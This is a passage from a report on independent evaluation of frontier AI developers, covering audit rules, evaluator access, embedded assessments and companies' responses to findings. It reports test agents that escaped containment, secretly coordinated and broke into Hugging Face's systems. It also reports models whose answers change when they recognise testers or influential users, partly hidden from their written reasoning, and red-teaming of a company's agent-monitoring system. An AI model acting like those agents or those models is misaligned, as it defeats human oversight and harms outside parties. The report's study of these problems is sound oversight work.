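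Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In her example, a firm helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow audit of them and then issues a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right that the Accord leaves these points open.

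Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The author has a similar commercial interest, but prices in Gujarat suggest that such undercutting was happening there, since audits sold for less than it cost to do them properly.

An audit of a company's controls also differs from a test of its model. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its safety plan without asking the model any new questions, so an audit cannot replace a held-out test.

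Two federal proposals would go further than the Accord. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. A draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI license the evaluators and protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection could encourage more organisations to do the work, but it would also remove a reason to do it carefully. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

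### Capture, shortages and the choice of risks

Outside evaluators can share the outlook of the companies they test even when those companies don't pay them. Kalkar and colleagues cite research from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, which found that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social and professional circles and think alike about AI risk. A fund that assigns evaluators would not change this if all the candidates came from those circles. Recruiting people from medicine, accounting or disability rights would help more, if they worked with technical specialists.

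If control moves to the government instead, an agency that licenses evaluators can favour those whose findings suit the administration, or withdraw a licence after an unwelcome report. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a non-governmental body could approve evaluators, as one does for American engineering degrees. They would keep this body separate from the evaluators and have another run the fund, so that no single institution could set the rules, choose the evaluator and judge the work.

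These plans need more qualified evaluators than now exist. The pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and some former employees may still hold shares in the companies they would test. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further. Kalkar and colleagues propose training, certificates and tests in which evaluators unknowingly work on a practice case with a known answer, but the institutions to run them do not yet exist. Until they do, a deadline such as the Accord's may lead companies to hire whoever is available.

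Desai warns that cost could also exclude smaller developers. It would help to scale fees to company size and to limit compulsory evaluation to higher-risk uses, since a system that screens job applicants needs more scrutiny than one that drafts emails. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessments only "where appropriate". That is a sensible way to save scarce expertise, but a weak safeguard if the developer decides when an assessment is appropriate.

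Kalkar and colleagues mainly object that the new rules concentrate on catastrophic risk, as the Illinois law and both federal proposals do. A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A tutoring system that taught children incorrect mathematics would not meet that standard, however many schools used it. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes a wider view of harm that includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm.

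Giving catastrophic risks priority in compulsory evaluations still makes sense because outsiders often need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. A school, by contrast, can test a tutoring system with its own pupils and lessons, but it may not know what changed when the developer updated the underlying model, or have anyone who can design a sound test. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let evaluators obtain information from both the developer and the organisation using the system, and eventually have both contribute to the fund.

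## What outside evaluators can see, and what follows from their findings

An outside evaluator usually reaches a model through an API, which lets a program send the model text and receive its answers. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, chooses which version to share, and gives access for a few weeks before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access, information and time can make such evaluations less rigorous.

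Developers also report fewer outside evaluations than internal ones. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly.

### What a test through an API leaves out

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access to a model:

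| Level | What the evaluator gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's inputs and outputs | Red teaming, and tests on unfamiliar subjects |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word | Searching for hidden triggers that change its behaviour, or for leaks of training data |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis, but not to copy the model | The same analyses as full access, with less risk of theft |
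| White-box | Everything | Tracing how the model's parts produce an answer |

They found that most outside assessments stop at the first level, which they compare to "asking a machine whether it is safe". The comparison fits tests of a model's intentions better than tests of its abilities, because a model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whatever is happening inside it.

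Full access to a model still reveals little about the company that made it. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on its own machines but could not learn from the weights how DeepSeek supervises the models its staff use. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) think this gap matters more now that developers use their most capable models to write code and run experiments. A model that a company builds only for its own use may never reach an outside evaluator, because outside tests are usually prompted by a planned release.

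Evaluators who receive only the finished model also cannot see how its behavior changed during training or look for the cause. A worrying behavior can appear partway through training and leave no visible trace in the final version. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, for example, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.

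### Differences between companies

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared outside safety testing at eight developers, using the developers' published documents and survey answers. The access column shows the most access that any one tester received.

| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Fullest access | Longest access before release | Testers' right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
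| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Early version, through an API | Not given | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR and CAISI | Version without safety training or filters | 2–3 weeks | After company review, for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Filters switched off | 3–5 weeks | Google's staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Version without safety training or filters | Over 5 weeks | After company review |
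| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | Version without safety training or filters | Not given | Freely, once the model is out |

The Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though some may have taken place.

Developers that gave outside testers generous access were not necessarily open about the testing. xAI reported giving testers the longest access but did not name them, so readers cannot ask them what they found. Google let its outside testers choose their methods, but had its own experts rate how serious the findings were and published the results itself.

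OpenAI reported that its staff were already using GPT-5 widely by the time outside evaluators finished testing it. A bad result could still have delayed the release, but it would have come too late to protect the company's own systems. xAI and Z.ai reported that outside testing of their models finished before their staff began using them widely.

These are 2025 models, and companies have since rewritten their safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, but finds that the leading companies' new frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

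### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They can test internal systems directly, question staff and read internal records. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". METR carried out the first one a year later.

METR (2026) sent one staff member, David Rein, to Anthropic for three weeks. He tested part of the company's system for monitoring and securing the AI agents its staff use by attacking it, and found several new weaknesses. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic fixed one weakness within 24 hours of METR pointing it out. METR described another as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure,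 so testers working through an API would probably have missed it.

The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

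OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 records of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out in their drafts that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the visit had been limited to two days, they would have seen only the first selection. To check how complete the larger set was, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

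The investigation had other limits. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, which left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the incident. Sol made several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule that out.

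Outside evaluators can also gather internal information without working inside a company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their internal use of AI, and METR did not need their approval to publish. METR could test some models directly, but it had less opportunity to check the companies' answers against their actual practices.

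### Access, redaction and escalation

In September 2026 the chief executives of two companies promised outside evaluators more access. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to hosting them continuously, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. The value of each promise depends on terms the companies and evaluators still have to settle.

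Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer grant every relevant request for access unless it gives the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. They want assessments to be continuous, because a developer can change its models and safeguards within weeks of an assessment. A developer that decides when each assessment happens may also invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. Unannounced assessments would prevent that, but they are hard to arrange when evaluators need security checks and supervised access.

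How much the public learns depends on redaction. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had over a hundred. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where noted. Under Amodei's narrower terms, Anthropic could remove material that is confidential, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not a finding because it was unfavourable.

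Somebody has to decide which category a passage belongs to. Lilian Edwards, a law professor interviewed by Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, expects that decision to be "political and commercial". Charnock and colleagues would give the final say over the report to the evaluator, who would also state whether any cuts affect its conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would bring back the problem of selective reporting. Publishing the dates and purpose of every assessment would at least show readers that a report was missing.

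Developers have some reason to be cautious about inviting outside evaluators. A US court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also demand an AI evaluator's notes. While assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid such legal risks by refusing them.

**Escalation** means taking a serious finding to someone who can act on it. METR's account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for this, and Anthropic's quick repair was voluntary. Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee be responsible for the company's response and that unresolved problems go to the board or a similar body. They add that the evaluator could go to the government in exceptional cases, but concede that this will be hard to agree on while companies can refuse assessments.

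### The worry about closeness

Edwards calls putting evaluators at desks among the staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes how auditors get a badge, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people most of all, because a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none if nobody can explain them.

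Charnock and colleagues respond by proposing safeguards from other industries. Like *Frontier AI Auditing*, they favour disclosure of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before job moves. They add that evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere could review the findings, and that evaluators could rotate between assessments. But each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems, and few organisations have enough staff to rotate.

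The American government stations inspectors at nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, which shows that permanent inspection is practical. Unlike a nuclear plant, however, an AI developer can turn METR away.

In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR says that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Rotating evaluators would do little to reduce this pressure, because a replacement from METR would have the same reason to protect METR's next invitation. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would do more.

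### Models that recognise the tester

Evaluators also have to consider whether a model behaves the same way for them as for everyone else. *User awareness in frontier models*, published in August 2026 by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, presents evidence that it may not. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude the same tasks while changing only the apparent user. They used Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the logged-in user's email address, and added a short note with the user's name and occupation.

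They tried 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. For each identity, Claude answered about 100 questions on each task: predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to requests that might be harmful. The table compares the well-known people in AI with the invented members of the general public.

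| Measure | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Claude's confidence that it would act as it predicted | −1.4 percentage points |
| Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grades it gave to answers, out of 10 | −0.11 |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence in the dilemmas | +4.0 percentage points |
| How often it reasoned before answering a borderline request | +10 percentage points |

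The average effects were small, but some individuals had much larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its predictions fell by 5.0 points. Chance typically moves a 100-question average by about 0.45 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. Zhong and colleagues stress that this implies nothing about the people concerned, and they think it very unlikely that anyone deliberately trained Claude to behave this way.

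Askell's name lowered confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In a full repeat with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the names of well-known people in AI again lowered the model's confidence, but Askell's ranked only 45th for overall effect. Newer models also tend to mention the user's identity less often in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 30% of its reasoning, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, so someone checking their reasoning for this behaviour would usually find no sign of it.

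The study probably overstates the effect on tests in general, because Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot first and expanded only the tasks that showed an effect. The tasks that showed no effect, which included judging whether a model had cheated, tended to have clear right answers. The researchers also asked Claude to estimate its chance of solving hard problems rather than to solve them. The results therefore give little reason to doubt a score on GPQA Diamond, but they matter more for tests of honesty, caution and willingness to help with something dangerous.

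For those tests, it makes little difference whether the tester works for the developer. A model may recognise an Anthropic employee from an email address, and even invented people with AI employers shifted Claude's answers slightly. Outside evaluators are just as recognisable. Greenblatt, who helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, had one of the two largest effects on Claude of all 280 identities. This does not undermine that investigation, which studied records of past behaviour and used a different model. An embedded evaluator with a company laptop and account might be even easier to identify. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent the effect, because the model is responding to the person who asks them.

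Testers could conceal who they are by using an ordinary name, but they would then miss any special treatment of powerful people. A better check is to run the same test under several identities and publish the differences. Chiodo would also sample what models do when nothing suggests they are being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not let testers anticipate new problems before they cause harm.

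### What developers did about the findings

A finding protects people only if someone acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such action. They collected reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, split them into separate findings, and narrowed these down in stages.

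| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about leading AI models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a documented company response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

To count as adverse, a finding had to rest on evidence from testing and point to a possible safety hazard as defined in developers' own published frameworks. This excluded complaints about matters the companies never promised to address. A response had to be a specific action in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the action publicly and link it explicitly to the finding. By this standard, 86% of the significant-risk findings had no response.

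That figure measures public documentation, and companies may have acted on many more findings. If developers published and credited 25 repairs, the count would be the same whether they had fixed 25 problems or all 179. Developers may keep a security repair secret to avoid helping attackers, or fix a fault without saying who found it. Anthropic's 24-hour repair is public because METR reported it, but a repair like that counts as undocumented unless the company also announces it and credits the evaluator. Developers had also had little time to respond to findings from August 2026.

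The 25 documented responses also have a weakness, because announcing a new safeguard does not show that it works. Even if developers quietly fixed most of the problems, customers and regulators could not tell which ones remained.

Casper and his colleagues found that only 40 of the 211 adverse findings had a documented influence on government policy, and only one led to a binding measure. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking that problems have been fixed, like those in food, medicine and transport. Casper has publicly supported stronger outside scrutiny as a co-author of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, but anyone can check the public record for responses his team missed.

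Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a procedure could work. The developer would send the evaluator and a supervising body a record of what it had changed and why. The evaluator would then retest the system in the setting where people use it and check that the fix had not caused related faults. The retest would need new examples, because the developer would already have seen the old ones.
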